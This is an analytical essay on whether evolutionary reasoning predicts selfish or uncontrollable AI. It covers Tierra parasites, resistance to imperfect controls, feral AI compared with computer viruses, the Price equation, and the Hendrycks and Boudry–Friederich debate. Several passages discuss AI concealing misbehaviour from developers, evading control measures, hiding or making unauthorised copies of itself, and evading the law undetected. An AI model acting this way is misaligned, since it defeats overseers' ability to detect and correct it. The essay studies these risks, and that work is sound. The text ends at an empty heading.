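The best-known comparison between people facing AI and animals facing people is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem". The ancestors of humans and gorillas split roughly ten million years ago, and the survival of gorillas now depends largely on what humans do. Russell asks whether people can keep control of their future in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

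People clear gorillas' forests for farms and mines, hunt them for meat and infect them with diseases, though hardly anyone hates them. When prey becomes scarce, its predators often go hungry and decline, which gives the prey a chance to recover. Gorillas get no such respite from people, because human numbers don't fall when gorilla numbers do. The comparison with advanced AI therefore works without assuming that the AI is hostile or needs us.

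However, gorillas did not design humans, so they could not shape what early humans wanted or test a few of them before releasing the rest. Developers can do both with AI, though they may do it badly. Humans also dominate because millions of them share knowledge and work together, not only because each one is intelligent. A lone person without tools could not overpower a gorilla. A clever AI in isolation might not be very powerful either, although AI systems can share what they learn much faster than people can.

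The comparison also depends on the more capable party having a use for what the weaker one needs. Humans want land and meat because they are animals, and we can't infer from facts about gorillas whether an AI would want anything comparable.

Gorillas do show how much protectors can achieve. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, their numbers fell to about 250 in the early 1980s. The population later passed 600 because people guarded the gorillas against poachers and treated their injuries. This is the closest thing in nature to Boudry's loyal AIs protecting us from feral ones, but the gorillas had no say in whether the protection continued.

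### Parasites in a computer

Parasites can appear in software without anyone designing them, as the ecologist Thomas Ray discovered with Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves. Each run in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) started with a single program, the ancestor, which had 80 instructions and did nothing except reproduce. It located the markers at its beginning and end, calculated its length from their positions, reserved a space of that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time.

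The memory had room for 60,000 instructions. When it was about 80% full, a routine Ray called the reaper began to delete programs, most often old and error-prone ones. Ray also made the copying slightly unreliable, with about one error for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Programs took turns to use the processor. If every turn was the same length, a shorter program finished copying itself in fewer turns, so selection favoured short programs.

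In most runs, parasites appeared within the first few million instructions the computer carried out. One arose when a single error changed a marker in the middle of the ancestor into the marker for its end. The mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run their neighbours' code without overwriting it, so the offspring could use the copying routine of any ancestor within reach. These parasites did not harm the ancestors directly, but they were shorter and competed with them for memory and processor time.

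Further programs followed in Ray's runs:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---:|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Used a host's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself and drove out the 45-instruction parasite |
| New parasite | 51 | Got past the host's resistance |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Copied itself and made parasites copy it |
| Cooperator | 61 | Copied itself only beside similar programs |
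| Cheater | 27 | Captured processor time that passed between cooperators |

The hyperparasite exploited the parasites' reliance on borrowed code. When a parasite ran the hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyperparasite's. The parasite's processor time then went into making more hyperparasites, and the parasites died out.

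That left a community of close relatives, and Ray points out that high relatedness supports the evolution of cooperation. He also saw an advantage in smaller size. The cooperators passed control to one another while reproducing, which helped them manage with shorter markers, and they ended up 24% shorter than the ancestor. Cheaters located between two cooperators then captured control as it passed from one to the other.

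Ray also switched mutation off to see how hosts and parasites affected each other's numbers. Populations of the ancestor and the 45-instruction parasite rose and fell in Lotka–Volterra cycles, because parasites failed to reproduce when hosts were scarce. Parasites could also preserve variety among hosts. When 20 kinds of host competed without parasites, eight remained after 30 million instructions, whereas 15 remained after 35 million when a parasite was present.

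According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. Ray had expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened.

The results depended on how Ray shared out processor time. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes rapid copying as the only selective pressure in Tierra, leading to shorter and shorter programs. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. But Ray could give longer programs longer turns on the processor. When he set the turns to favour neither long nor short programs, lengths in the 80s prevailed for at least 178 million executed instructions, then abruptly gave way to lengths of 400 to 800.

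Tierra shows that programs can evolve to exploit one another without intelligence, drives or violent ancestors, but not that software will do so wherever people use it. Ray deliberately supplied programs that copied themselves, errors they could pass on and a shortage of memory, then left the outcome to selection. Conditions are very different for an AI model that sits on a company's servers until someone copies it.

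### Why imperfect control breeds resistance

Tierra's resistant hosts and new parasites were in an arms race, in which each side's improvements change what selection favours on the other. Fortuna and colleagues describe similar contests in Avida, a later system in which parasites steal processor time from their hosts. A parasite can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same calculations. Hosts that perform different ones therefore do better, until parasites evolve to perform those too. Resistance can slow a host's reproduction, since performing more calculations requires a longer program that takes longer to copy, and such disadvantages can keep resistance from spreading.

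The two sides of an arms race need not be under equal pressure. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs pointed out in 1979 that a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so selection acts more strongly on the rabbit's speed. In a contest between people and feral software, the software would be in the rabbit's position, because a program that lost would face deletion, while a person who lost would usually lose only some money or data. But people, unlike foxes, can study what beat them and design a better defence within days.

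But a better defence can also create resistance. Suppose that a control measure removes 99% of ordinary copies in each round but only 10% of a resistant variant that starts at one in a million. The ratio of resistant to ordinary copies is then multiplied by $0.9/0.01=90$ in every round, so after $t$ rounds it is about

$$10^{-6}\times 90^{\,t}$$

Suppose each round of a control removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 10% of resistant ones, and that 1,000 of a billion copies are resistant at the start. Three rounds remove more than 99.999% of the copies, leaving about 1,000 ordinary ones and 729 resistant ones. A fourth round leaves about 10 ordinary copies and 656 resistant ones. If the survivors double before each further round, the resistant population grows by 80% a round despite the control. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in the same way.

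Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply this reasoning to AI. In a passage that Boudry quotes and accepts, they argue that any control on evolving AI will select for the ability to evade it unless the control is completely effective. The argument is sound provided that the AIs that escape control keep reproducing and pass on whatever let them escape. If AIs can't copy themselves, a control may still miss 1% of them, but selection won't increase that share.

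Selection can also work this way when people do the copying. Suppose a developer rejects 99% of models that misbehave openly but only 10% of those that misbehave when nobody is watching. If it builds successors from the rest, concealment spreads, because models that hide their misbehavior are more likely to be copied than models that misbehave openly.

Resistance isn't inevitable. A population of a thousand would probably contain no resistant copy, so early action could eliminate the whole population. Combining measures also helps. If one copy in a million resists the first measure, one in a million resists the second, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in a trillion resists both. Doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at once for this reason. Vaccination has helped eradicate smallpox and rinderpest, a disease of cattle, although Boudry counts smallpox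 as the only infectious disease that humans have eradicated.

### Computer viruses as a natural experiment

Boudry regards computer viruses as the closest analogue of feral AI. A new virus may have an advantage at first because nobody has seen it before. Defenders then study it and update their protection long before it has reached every computer. He argues that this contest has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome.

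The record does favour him, but some attacks have been much faster than the response. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that spreads between computers without human help, infected about 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Defenders recovered because Slammer kept exploiting the same flaw instead of switching to new ones.

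Most computer viruses can't evolve unaided because ordinary machine code is too brittle, as Farmer and Belin recognised. An instruction may make the computer jump to a numbered place in memory, and if an error changes the number, the program usually fails. Ray avoided this problem in Tierra by having programs jump to patterns of markers instead of numbered places, and by using only 32 instructions. A language from the programming game Core War seems to have ten instructions, but Ray calculated that it has about 100 billion if the numbers inside them are counted too.

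Some computer viruses rewrite their code to escape detection, but a programmer designed the rewriting. If every copy disguises itself in a new way, a disguise that works doesn't pass to the next generation, and Lewontin's condition of inheritance fails. This doesn't make evolution impossible. *Imitation of Life* (2011) describes a self-copying Windows program whose programmer used a specially designed code and found it more robust against mutation than ordinary machine code. Ray had kept his creatures inside a simulated computer partly because evolving viruses on real machines could be hard to eradicate.

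The decades-long contest over computer viruses has therefore mostly been between human attackers and human defenders. It is weaker evidence about software that can improve itself, as Farmer and Belin thought artificial organisms might one day do. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest, as reported in the South African magazine Stuff, that a language model could predict what it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that does it, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from other lineages. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they add that AI systems have already made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They accept that this did not result from evolution, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

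Defenders can use capable models too, and feral AI should be easier to detect than viruses. Slammer was 376 bytes long and could run on any vulnerable machine. A leading AI model takes up hundreds of gigabytes or more and needs a rack of expensive chips, whose owner would probably notice somebody else using them.

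## How blind selection differs from deliberate design

The parasites in the Tierra simulation arose from random copying errors and lasted only if they reproduced. Developers change an AI model for a reason and decide whether to keep the result. Each difference between these two kinds of process may weaken, or occasionally strengthen, conclusions about AI drawn from evolution.

### Evolution as a mindless optimiser

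Yudkowsky contrasted natural selection with deliberate design in a series of essays in November 2007, including "An Alien God" and "Evolutions Are Stupid". He treated natural selection as an optimiser because it produces things as improbable and well suited to a task as an eye. But it has no mind or overall purpose. In one of his examples, foxes are well built for catching rabbits and rabbits for escaping foxes, which would be an odd combination for a single designer to want.

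Yudkowsky thought natural selection was weak. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), he repeats the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that an hour of a graduate student's work can achieve what a billion years of evolution could not. He adds that, as far as biologists know, evolution has produced a fully rotating wheel only three times in 3.85 billion years. Kenyon's comparison is a little unfair, because evolution produced the student's brain, which no engineer can build. Still, selection and engineering are clearly good at different things.

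### Where new variants come from

Mutations are random in the sense that an organism's needs don't determine which ones occur. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and even a helpful one usually disappears. By a standard approximation, a new mutation that gives its carriers 3% more offspring has about a 6% chance of spreading through a large population, because the first few carriers may die by accident. A developer who finds an improvement, by contrast, can put it into every copy of the system.

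Directed changes can also be much larger than random mutations. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects that advanced AIs could design immediate successors that have little in common with them. A species that has been harmless for a thousand years will probably be harmless next year, but we can't be as confident that a company's next model will be harmless because its earlier ones were. We also can't assume that a harmful trait will eventually appear, as we might with random mutation and enough time, because developers may steer away from it.

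Evolution also has to go through forms that work. Every ancestor of every living animal survived long enough to reproduce, so selection could not take a species through an unworkable design to reach a better one. Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape. A population climbs the nearest hill and may get stuck at the top, even if there is a higher hill across the valley.

*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes how severely interactions between sites in a genome can limit selection in a standard model. A population starts with a random genome of five million sites and changes one site at a time. If the sites affect fitness independently, selection eventually changes about three quarters of them and reaches the best possible genome. If every site affects what all the others do, evolution stops after about 17 helpful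 mutations, because any further single change would reduce fitness. Real genomes fall somewhere between these extremes.

Engineers can take a program apart, leave it broken for a month and put it back together differently, whereas every ancestor of a living animal had to survive long enough to reproduce. An AI may therefore have a kind of mind that could never have evolved. An animal that didn't care whether it lived would probably leave no descendants, but an AI model with the same indifference can last for years because people pay for its electricity and repair its servers. This difference supports the argument from absent ancestry more strongly than any of the others.

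Selection also lacks foresight. A plant species can't evolve drought resistance in anticipation of a dry climate a century from now. Developers can test a model for a danger that has never occurred, and they can decide not to build the model at all. But foresight helps only if developers predict the danger correctly and act on the prediction.

### What successors inherit

A chimpanzee who learns to crack nuts doesn't pass the skill on in her genes, so her young have to learn it too. An AI model's parameters contain what it has learned, so copying them passes all of it on. This is the "Lamarckian" inheritance that Farmer and Belin expected in artificial life.

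Because AI models can be copied, a bad habit can become common in one step. If a model learns late in training to flatter its users, every copy will flatter them, whether or not flattery helps the model spread. A widespread and complicated behaviour in animals is usually a sign that selection once favoured it, but in AI models it may only be a sign that one widely copied model had it.

The difference between blind selection and deliberate design also weakens the prediction that AI will make a sudden leap in ability during training. Some writers expect such a leap because human abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards. Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture let humans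 keep and build on what earlier generations had learned. AI developers already keep what their models learn, so they can't get the same sudden gain by starting to do so, though they might get one in some other way.

Developers also copy parts between unrelated systems. Animals get nearly all their genes from their parents, but *evolution is dumb and slow right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some bacteria take in DNA from other bacteria. That DNA has already worked somewhere, so using it is less wasteful than randomly changing DNA that works. Similarly, AI companies routinely adopt one another's published methods, use the same data and train new models on the output of old ones.

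A component of an AI system can spread even if the system it came from disappears. This weakens the prediction that AI lineages will compete as species do, since two rival products may share most of their important components. It also means that a safety improvement or a hidden flaw can reach many companies' models within months.

### Who chooses what gets copied

Breeders choose which domesticated animals reproduce, whereas nobody makes that choice for wild animals. When people select AI systems in a similar way, a system's fitness depends on what people want, so it can spread by being useful or pleasant, without taking anything from anyone.

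Deliberate selection doesn't always produce a good outcome. Dog breeders who wanted flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe, though breeders can at least change what they breed for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists selection by the people who deploy and use AI agents as a risk factor, because it can lead to undesirable behaviour.

Developers now largely control both how AIs are designed and which ones to run. Harris models a future in which AIs design their own successors and people decide only which of them to run.

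### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the effect of choosing what to copy from the effect of changing it. In the form that Harris derives, with slightly different symbols, it is

$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\,z\right)+\sum_n x_n\frac{f_n}{\bar f}\,(z'_n-z_n)$$

Here $n$ labels the types in a population, $x_n$ is the share of the population that belongs to type $n$, $f_n$ is that type's fitness, and $\bar f$ is the average fitness. The trait being studied has the value $z_n$ in type $n$ and the average value $z'_n$ among that type's offspring. Its average across the population is $\bar z$, which changes by $\Delta\bar z$ from one generation to the next. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if types with more of the trait tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer.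 The symbol $\sum_n$ means the sum over all types.

The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average value from one generation to the next into two terms. The first term is the effect of selection. The second is zero if offspring are just like their parents. In animals the second term mostly reflects mutation, but for AI systems it also includes redesign and retraining.

Suppose that half of a population cooperates ($z=1$) and half does not ($z=0$), and that non-cooperators leave two copies each while cooperators leave one. Average fitness is 1.5. The first term is

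$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac{1}{1.5}\times 1-\tfrac12=-\tfrac16$$

Selection alone therefore cuts the share of cooperators from 50% to 33%. Now suppose designers turn half of the non-cooperators' offspring into cooperators. Those offspring make up two thirds of the new generation, so the second term is $\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=+\tfrac13$. The total change is $+\tfrac16$, so the share of cooperators rises from 50% to 67%.

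Selection favoured the non-cooperators throughout, but they still became less common. So evidence that selection favours selfish AI systems is not enough to show that they will become more common. We also need to know how much developers change the systems in each generation, and in what direction.

The designers have to keep converting offspring, though. If they stopped when cooperators reached 67%, selection would cut that share to 50% in one generation and 33% in the next. If they continued but converted only a tenth of the non-cooperators' offspring each generation, cooperators would settle at 20%. Designers can also push against cooperation. If customers pay more for an AI agent that bargains ruthlessly, both terms could be negative.

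### How much selection can write into a genome

Selection acts only through births and deaths, and several researchers have tried to work out how fast this can add information to a genome, measured in bits. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so if a pair of animals has 16 young and only two survive to breed, selection has supplied at most three bits.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a bound that he first published in 1995. If pairs have $B$ offspring on average, then over the long run the species gains less than about

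$$\log_2\frac{B}{2}$$

bits per generation, which is one bit if $B=4$. He counts information in the traits of the whole species. For example, a species with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed animals gains one bit if all of them come to have blue eyes. He says that the bound holds with sexual reproduction, but accepts that his proof was not rigorous.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, mutation alone gives about one bit per generation, but sex can give something like $\sqrt G$ bits, where $G$ is the size of the genome in bits. With $G=10^8$, that is 10,000 bits. Sex shuffles the parents' genes, so some offspring get many more good ones than others, and keeping the fitter half raises average fitness quickly.

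MacKay assumed that each good gene adds separately to fitness. Worden calls this absurd because an eye or a chain of chemical reactions fails if one essential part is missing. He is right about essential parts, but his further argument that fitness is more like a product than a sum matters less than he suggests. If each good gene multiplied fitness by 1.01 instead of adding to it, the same offspring would be in the fitter half, and MacKay's model depends only on which offspring are in that half.

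Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit on how fast selection can accumulate information. They measure information by how much selection changes the odds of what evolves, compared with chance alone. The limit is $kNC$ bits per generation, where $N$ is the population size, $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents, and $C$ measures how much fitness varies. Populations can approach this limit only if selection on each gene is weak. With $N=10{,}000$, $k=2$ and $C=0.03$, it is 600 bits per generation, which over a million generations would add up to a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity. They doubt that this much accumulated, because some selection was probably strong and its direction may have changed.

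Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much genetic information selection can protect from copying errors. He reasoned that it takes one death to remove each harmful mutation and that mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million, and concluded that the human genome could hold at most 25 megabytes of meaningful information. His own simulation did not confirm this limit, and he asked readers not to cite the calculation. His likely mistake was overlooking that one death can remove several harmful mutations at once.

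The estimates range from about one bit per generation to thousands, depending mainly on how genes combine and how strong selection is. For scale, 600 bits is 75 bytes, enough to store about a dozen English words.

When a company tries 1,000 variants of an AI model and keeps the best one, its choice supplies about ten bits of information. That is far too little to specify a complicated new behaviour, so the complicated behaviour of AI models must come mostly from training and design. But ten bits can be enough to bring out a behaviour that is already there. Worden imagines moles in which a gene has switched off the growth of eyes while the instructions for making them remain. Their descendants could regain complete eyes within a few generations. Similarly, if training has already taught some variants to deceive, choosing one of those is enough to make deception standard.

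### Gradient descent

Gradient descent, which produces most of a model's abilities, resembles selection in some ways and engineering in others. Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, its error is $(w-3)^2$, and $w$ is 1. The error is 4 and its slope is −4, so raising $w$ slightly will reduce the error. If gradient descent raises $w$ by a tenth of the slope's size, $w$ becomes 1.4 and the error falls to 2.56. Real training does this for every parameter at once.

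Random mutation would train a large model far more slowly than gradient descent does. In a model with a billion parameters, a small random change typically alters the error only about one thirty-thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same size, and about half of such changes increase the error.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineering by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Mutation and the mixing of genes | The slope of the error | Reasoning and experiment |
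| Poor intermediate versions | Tend to die out | Stay in training | Last as long as the engineer wants |
| Foresight | None | None | Some |
| Who sets the target | Nobody | The developer | The engineer |
| Who specifies the mechanism | Nobody | Nobody | The engineer |

Gradient descent is directed and fast, but each step depends only on the current parameters and examples. It doesn't account for what the model will do after release. Engineers choose the data, the measure of error and the model's general layout, but they don't specify the resulting mechanism and often struggle to understand it.

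*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals, so anyone who compares it to the error measure in training has to justify the comparison. The two do differ, because a developer writes down the error measure and can change it, whereas nobody wrote down what counts as fitness. However, the argument from human evolution doesn't require evolution to have goals. It relies on the similarity in the last row of the table, which is that both processes strengthen whatever gets results without anyone deciding how the results come about. This similarity may or may not be enough to produce a mismatch like the one between human goals and fitness.

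### Byrnes against the evolution analogy

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argued that evolution is a poor model of how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason about almost anything. He defined the analogy by three claims:

1. People will run an "outer" algorithm, such as gradient descent, that searches for an "inner" one.
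2. The outer algorithm will do most of the design work, so people won't understand how the inner one learns.
3. The inner algorithm will be the AGI, and will work without the outer one.

Evolution and the human brain fit all three. Byrnes notes that a person can answer a hard question without further generations of evolution. He expected AGI to fit at most two.

He preferred to compare the genome to programmers' code, a person's lifetime learning to training, and an adult to the trained model. In this comparison, the programmers correspond to evolution.

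Byrnes's argument against blind search is partly historical. People who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding flying machines over many generations, and people invented all the well-known learning algorithms. He also argued that a blind search would be too slow if every trial version had to learn about the world from scratch, because a single trial might take months and the search would need thousands. Programmers could carry knowledge over from one version to the next, but then they would have to design the way the system stores it, and the inner algorithm would no longer be a mystery to them. Byrnes also expected a blind search to find inefficient programs. For example, a program might clumsily imitate list-sorting with matrix multiplications when the chip could sort the list directly.

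One reader objected by citing a 2021 study in which an automated search rediscovered a well-known learning algorithm. Byrnes replied that people had written nearly all of the surrounding program and made sure the algorithm was among the options, so the search contributed at most 104 bits. Another reader noted that machine learning, unlike aircraft design, already depends on enormous automated searches, and thought any loss of efficiency would be well under tenfold. This reader also pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could read an article and then answer questions about it, which looks like a way of learning that nobody designed. Byrnes answered that this was the wrong kind of learning for AGI, because the model could not keep building new ideas on earlier ones unless its parameters changed.

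Byrnes seems right that people still invent the main learning algorithms. His doubts about models with fixed parameters look weaker than they did in 2021. Models of GPT-3's general type are now far more capable, and companies still usually fix the parameters before release. These models come closer to the case he thought would best suit the evolution analogy, though AGI may still need the continual learning he described.

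He said he had no idea which route would make it easier to build a safe AGI, and he expected very difficult alignment problems on both. If his argument is right, we should learn about AI training more from how people acquire their aims during their lives than from how evolution shaped the brain.

### Planning processes and planning products

Selection can't plan, but it produced humans, who can. Its limits are therefore a poor guide to what its products can do. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that information can pass from the environment into the genome only so fast, and that evolved learning can get around this limit. A child can learn in an afternoon that a certain berry makes people ill, whereas selection would need many deaths to produce an inborn dislike of it.

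As with natural selection, the process of design can differ from what it produces. Engineers plan carefully when they make a toaster, but the toaster does not plan anything. An AI agent, however, may make plans of its own that its engineers did not foresee and would not like. Even without an instinct for survival, or ancestors that had one, it could decide to hide a spare copy of itself because it can't finish its task if someone deletes it.

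As *The Selfish Machine* argues, alien life might share our vices because natural selection almost certainly produced it. We can't infer the same about a complicated AI, because people can also design complicated things. A designed AI need not have the drives that evolution produces, but it still might. For example, a company that builds an expensive robot will probably train it to avoid damage, even though no earlier robot had to survive.

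## Whether competition among AI developers will breed selfish systems

Developers decide which AI systems to copy and build on, but competition limits their choices. A company that spends an extra six months making a model safer may lose its customers. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this pressure will produce selfish AI systems even if hardly anyone wants them. Boudry and Friederich replied that he had confused breeding with natural selection. In 2026, three scientists argued in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that breeding AI could be dangerous too.

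### Hendrycks's argument

With its assumptions spelled out, Hendrycks's argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition between companies and between countries weakens people's control over which systems spread.
3. Without that control, selection favours selfish systems.
4. The mechanisms that make animals cooperate will not make AI systems cooperate with people.
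5. Therefore the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and people may lose control of their future.

It is fairly easy to show that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks expects many different systems, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. He also points out that inheritance doesn't require copying. A developer that trains a new model from scratch usually reuses data and methods from the old one, so the two resemble each other. He gives web browsers as an example from ordinary software. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread through a rival's product.

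Whether selection makes AI systems selfish depends on which traits it favors, as well as how intense it is. Hendrycks overlooks this when he concludes that the only open question is how intense the selection will be. Dairy farmers have selected cows intensely for decades, and the result has been higher milk yields because that is the trait they selected for.

Hendrycks's more interesting claim is that competition pushes people to give up control of AI systems. A company might start by checking everything its AI system does. After a year without a serious mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them. It then replaces its detailed instructions with a broad goal, and gives the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire people. Competitors have to do the same or fall behind. Hendrycks gives a starker example from war. If commanders believe that there is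 a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but that they will certainly lose the war without them, they may well accept the risk.

He thinks this trade has been going on for some time. Engineers could read the rules that IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed when it beat the world champion in 1997. Nobody can read a modern language model that way, and such models have acquired skills their developers didn't foresee. The history fits his account, but competition may not be the main cause. Developers would probably have given up hand-written rules even without rivals, because nobody knew how to write rules for holding a conversation.

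Hendrycks shows why selection would favour selfishness by comparing an AI agent that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. He expects selection to favour systems that seem more useful than they are, for much the same reason. Selection may also favour systems that are hard to remove. If a hospital can't function without one AI system but could replace another in an afternoon, the first will probably last longer, whether or not it is better.

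But whether the less scrupulous agent spreads depends on law enforcement. Suppose that each offence earns a company an extra $100,000 and that regulators catch one offence in twenty. If the fine is $1 million, an offence costs $50,000 on average, so breaking the law is profitable and other companies have a reason to copy the agent. If the fine is $3 million and competition is just as fierce, an offence costs $150,000 on average and the law-abiding agent does better.

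The premise about cooperation mostly follows from the conditions biologists have identified for cooperation. An AI far more capable than people would gain little by trading favours with them, and it is not related to them. Hendrycks adds that groups of only AI systems would outcompete groups that included people once people had nothing to contribute.

Hendrycks also considers whether AI systems might become more moral as they become more intelligent. He says that relying on this would mean assuming that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that AI systems would act on them. An AI might instead conclude that it should maximise total pleasure, and that digital minds produce more of it than people do with the same resources. He is right that reasoning doesn't guarantee kindness, but that doesn't make selfishness likely, so his prediction still depends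 on what selection favours.

### What Hendrycks would do about it

Hendrycks doesn't consider the outcome inevitable. He proposes several overlapping safeguards, since he expects each of them to have holes.

Some safeguards concern the AI system itself. Developers could give it a "moral parliament", a simulated debate in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. If utilitarians held 40% of the seats, they would have to bargain with the rest. Developers could also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions even when nobody is watching, and tools that inspect a model's internal workings for signs of deception. Hendrycks warns that an honesty check could miss a system that had deceived itself, such as one that sincerely but wrongly believed its plan was safe.

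Hendrycks also proposes institutional safeguards. One draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that people in small societies band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. AI systems, with human help, could form a similar alliance, which Hendrycks calls an AI Leviathan. It would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and it could be disastrous if its members turned on people. Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation and to cooperate to reduce competitive pressure. He would withhold rights from AI systems for several decades, because rights could prevent people from removing dangerous ones, and would avoid building systems that can suffer.

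Many of these measures would work by changing which AI systems spread. If the measures succeeded, people would be breeding AI, which Boudry and Friederich think is already happening.

### More and less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but in *The Selfish Machine* they object that Hendrycks switches between two kinds of selection. To show that AI systems will evolve, he uses a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, but his reasons for expecting selfishness come from cases in which nobody was doing the selecting. Hendrycks had said in an appendix that the distinction has little theoretical importance. They reply that any prediction about which traits will spread depends on it.

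They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who proposed in 2009 that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He compares populations along several dimensions, which together form a "Darwinian space". These include how faithfully parents pass on their traits, whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and whether success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. Bacteria in a flask score highly on all three. Empires are a marginal case, because some grow faster than others but it is hard to say when an empire has had offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because their copies don't vary.

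AI development also looks like a marginal case of natural selection, since companies borrow from one another and may redesign a model completely between versions. But Boudry and Friederich care most about how much intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct it by designing new variants or by choosing among them, and choosing matters more. Even if variants arose at random, obedience would spread if buyers kept picking the obedient ones.

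This seems right, but a breeder can control reproduction completely and still breed for the wrong thing. A farmer who keeps hens in shared cages and breeds from the best individual layers may be favouring hens that bully their cagemates. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir bred instead from families that did well as a group, and yearly deaths fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations. A company that ranked its AI agents by individual sales could make the farmer's mistake and favour ruthless agents without meaning to.

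### Domestication

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, because most choose their own mates, but AI models qualify easily. As Boudry and Friederich point out, OpenAI's GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for gentleness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks them. Competition to reproduce can be as harsh among dogs as in the wild, but it rewards different traits. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domestication makes an animal safe. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

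Unlike a dog, an AI might be able to deceive its breeders. If it understood how developers choose which systems to keep, it could hide any trait they would reject. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

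Boudry and Friederich are right about the origin of selfishness, but selection can still spread a habit of concealment that began in training. They accept that deceptive AI could be catastrophic in ways that don't involve gradual evolution, but leave those cases out of their paper.

### The Russian foxes

The most famous test of breeding for docility began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed tame silver foxes in Siberia. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most from a fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut, who worked with him and continued the experiment after his death, described it in the magazine American Scientist in 1999.

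When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food and tried to stroke it. The experimenters repeated this every month until the pup was six or seven months old, and then graded it. Foxes that fled or bit received the lowest grade. The experimenters typically selected no more than 5% of males and about 20% of females to breed. They didn't train the foxes, because they wanted any change in tameness to be inherited. By the sixth generation they had to add a new top grade, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do.

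Elite foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth. By 1999, after 40 years and 45,000 foxes, the figure was 70 to 80%. The institute also bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became more aggressive.

Some of the tame foxes had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, and the experiment became the standard evidence that such features come with tameness. Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this in 2020 by tracing the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. They found that some of these features were present long before Belyaev began. Trut and her colleagues disputed the comparison with the Canadian foxes. The criticism makes the experiment a poor guide to how quickly a truly wild animal can be domesticated, but it doesn't undermine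 the finding that selection made the foxes tamer.

The fox experiment shows that fierce competition does not always produce selfishness. Most of the foxes left no offspring, and the population became friendlier. But Belyaev and Trut had advantages that an AI company lacks. They wanted only tameness, no rival could gain by skipping the test for it, and the foxes did not know what the test was for.

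### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

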